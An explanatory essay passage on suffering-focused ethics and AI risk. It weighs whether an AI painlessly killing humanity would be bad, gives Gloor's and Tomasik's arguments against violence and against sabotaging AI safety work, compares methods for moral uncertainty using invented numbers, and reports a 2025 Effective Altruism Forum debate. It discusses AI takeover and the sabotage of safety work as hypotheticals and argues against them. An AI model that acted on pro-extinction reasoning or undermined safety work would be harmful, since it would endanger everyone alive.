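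A harder case is an AI that kills everybody instantly, without warning or pain. Equivalence theorists will disagree about this case because they differ on whether death can harm a person who never experiences it. If it can, the AI has done something terrible to eight billion people. A view that counts only suffering leaves out that harm, which is why Smart made his ruler's weapon painless. People who give suffering priority but also think that killing wrongs the victim can condemn the act without claiming that the world needed more happy people.

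Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and thinks preventing such a catastrophe is very important because of the harm it would do to the people alive at the time. They might suffer more than the victims of other disasters, since they could not take comfort in knowing that life would go on elsewhere.

What the AI does after human extinction could change the pro-extinctionist's verdict. Torres describes the improvement that extinction would bring as an end to human misery and to the damage people do to nature. If the AI then filled galaxies with suffering workers, the result would be far worse than the world before extinction. Some definitions of human extinction hide this possibility. Bostrom has defined "humanity" as intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would include the AI, so by that definition the AI could kill every human being without causing human extinction.

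### Why suffering-focused writers reject violence

Gloor thinks morality includes both care for others and respect for what they want to do with their lives. Concern for suffering might lead someone to be indifferent to human extinction or even favor it, but most people want to live and want humanity to continue. Someone who takes both parts of morality seriously can't treat those wishes as an obstacle. Gloor concludes that people with downside-focused views should not increase extinction risks and should look for more cooperative ways to reduce suffering.

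Other reasons are strategic. Tomasik expects others to keep developing AI and space technology whatever suffering reducers do, and eventually to hold most of the world's power. Opposing them has a very small chance of complete success, while bargaining has a much better chance of partial success, in which they expand into space but take more precautions against suffering. Suppose opposition had a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering at stake, while a bargain had a 50% chance of preventing a tenth of it. The bargain would prevent five times as much suffering in expectation. A bargain would also be useful if Tomasik is wrong about space and colonization turns out to reduce suffering.

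Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by working against the other, but both do worse if both do this than if both cooperate. If one group spends a million dollars promoting space settlement and another spends a million opposing it, the two campaigns may cancel out. The groups could agree to spend the two million on something both value. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated game, the most successful strategies never betrayed the other player first. He concludes that suffering reducers shouldn't start a conflict, though they might stop cooperating for a while if the other side ignored their concerns.

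Gloor thinks people who work to prevent extinction also have obligations. Their work may be making the future worse by the standards of downside-focused views, so he suggests that they offset some of that expected harm by supporting work on s-risks.

Tomasik also worries that hostility would harm the cause. Nearly everyone already dislikes suffering, so suffering reducers have an unusually large number of potential allies, but a few violent people could drive many of them away. He notes that critics of technology are still tainted by association with the Unabomber, who killed people with mail bombs, and that violent activists have damaged the reputation of the animal movement.

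An attempt to cause a catastrophe could also make the future worse, since most catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild. If the civilization they built were modestly crueler than the present one, expected suffering could rise, even without counting the victims' suffering.

Sabotaging AI safety work carries a similar danger, because it could cause near misses as well as takeovers. Even if human control produces 120 units of suffering and a takeover produces 90, one near miss for every 29 extra takeovers would be enough for sabotage to increase suffering. Nobody can predict the effects of sabotage nearly that precisely.

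Gloor points out that this problem extends well beyond disputes about the value of happiness. He imagines two altruists who share the same values but disagree about whether the future will be good. If the pessimist felt entitled to sabotage the optimist's projects, the optimist could feel entitled to do the same, and altruists would spend their time undermining each other over forecasts that neither side could prove.

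### Whether these reasons hold on a lexical view

On a lexical view, no amount of ordinary good can outweigh extreme suffering. Whether promises, friendships and other people's plans can outweigh it depends on how much of morality the view is meant to cover. If the view only ranks outcomes, a person can combine it with a rule against killing and refuse to break the rule for a better outcome. If preventing extreme suffering is the whole of morality, the respect for others that Gloor appeals to matters only as far as it helps prevent such suffering.

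The strategic reasons apply in either case, because they are about how to reduce suffering. Someone who cares only about extreme suffering still has reason to want allies, to bargain with more powerful groups, and to avoid a disaster that would leave a crueler civilization behind. Backfiring is more serious on a lexical view, because no other kind of benefit could make up for adding to extreme suffering.

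But strategic reasons depend on the facts, and they don't apply to Smart's ruler, whose weapon can't fail and who will leave nobody behind to retaliate. No real person is in that position, and anyone who believed they were would almost certainly be mistaken. On a strictly lexical view, people should act on even a tiny expected reduction in extreme suffering, whatever else is lost, so a confident person with a bad forecast could persuade themselves to do something terrible. Suffering reducers would therefore do better to treat the rule against violence as fixed than to reconsider it whenever someone produces a new argument. A strictly lexical view can support that policy, but it gives no grounds for objecting to killing everyone if that really would minimize expected extreme suffering.

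### Being unsure which view is right

Many people who take suffering-focused ethics seriously are not certain of it. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the total view and to a view that counts only suffering. They can do ordinary safety work, do safety work aimed at preventing the worst outcomes, or do nothing. The numbers below are invented and show how much better or worse each option is than doing nothing.

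| | Total view | Suffering-only view |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety work | +970 | −30 |
| Work aimed at the worst outcomes | +500 | +20 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In this example, ordinary safety work adds 1,000 units of happiness and 30 of suffering. The targeted work adds 480 units of happiness and removes 20 of suffering.

The person could assume that a unit of suffering is equally bad on both views and average the two views' scores. Ordinary safety work then scores 470 and the targeted work 260, even though the person thinks there is a 50% chance that ordinary work does harm. The total view largely determines the result because it also counts happiness, and so much happiness is at stake.

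Someone might object that this gives the suffering-only view hardly any influence, although the person finds it just as plausible. A second method divides the first column by 970 and the second by 50, so that each view has the same distance between its best and worst options. Ordinary work then averages 0.20 and the targeted work about 0.46, so this method favors the targeted work. MacAskill has proposed a related method, variance voting, which equalizes the spread of each view's scores and also favors the targeted work here.

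The person's moral credences and predictions are the same in both cases, and only the method for comparing the stakes has changed. Philosophers have no agreed way to choose a method. Gloor mentions another idea, which is to imagine a parliament where each view has delegates in proportion to its credibility. The delegates would probably settle on the targeted work, since it's the only option that both sides prefer to doing nothing.

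A lexical view, which holds that some suffering is worse than any finite loss of happiness, makes the comparison even harder. Under the first method, even a 1% credence in this view could determine every decision. The second method avoids this if someone can first put the view's ranking on a finite scale, but it's not obvious how to do that or whether the result would still represent the view.

Some people argue that anyone with even a small credence (1% to 20%) in views that value a large happy future should make preventing extinction a top priority, because of its option value. Gloor, like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, thinks option value is a much weaker reason than it seems. He prefers a mix of projects that do well on several plausible views. The mix includes AI policy and safety work that takes care to avoid the worst failures.

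He also suggests that people could cooperate without settling the question for themselves. They could estimate which moral views people tend to reach after long reflection, then support projects that serve all of those views in proportion. This would avoid a lot of argument, but only if the estimate was roughly right.

### The 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated a version of these questions from March 17 to 23, 2025, namely whether, "on the margin", it is better to reduce the chance of extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive (*Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). They could place their avatar on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" and attach a comment (Tremlett, *Announcing*, 2025).

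Commenters' positions ranged from fairly strong agreement to one step short of the strongest disagreement. In the forum's *Discussion Thread*, several people who leaned towards preventing extinction said they doubted that anybody knows how to improve the distant future. One negative utilitarian wrote that extinction is not bad in itself and that people should focus on the quality of future lives. Another participant, sympathetic to work on s-risks, thought preventing extinction could well do more harm than good but was also very unsure that anyone could improve the future.

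One person argued that the future looks bad on average, so preventing extinction only adds to the harm. Someone asked why, in that case, they shouldn't try to increase the risk of extinction. A participant replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules against lying and killing, but that people can still try to persuade others to stop work that seems harmful, which breaks no such rule.

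The votes are not good evidence of what people in general think, or even of what effective altruists think. Forum users chose whether to take part, and they were unusually interested in the distant future. They could also see other people's positions and change their own. They weren't all answering the same question, either. A footnote defined "our" extinction as the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, so an AI killing every human might not count as extinction. One voter ignored the footnote because it changed the ordinary meaning of the statement so much. The organizers then considered counting an AI takeover as extinction unless the AI was conscious or morally valuable, but another participant objected that people who disagree about what is valuable would then disagree about what counts as extinction.

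In *jackva's quick takes*, a forum user argued that holding the debate in public was a mistake. Few projects clearly fall on one side of the question, jackva argued, so answering it would change little, and weighing extinction against other losses makes the movement look out of touch to most people who want to do good. Tomasik has the same worry about the effect on reputation of hostility towards space settlement, but here the discussion alone could do the harm.
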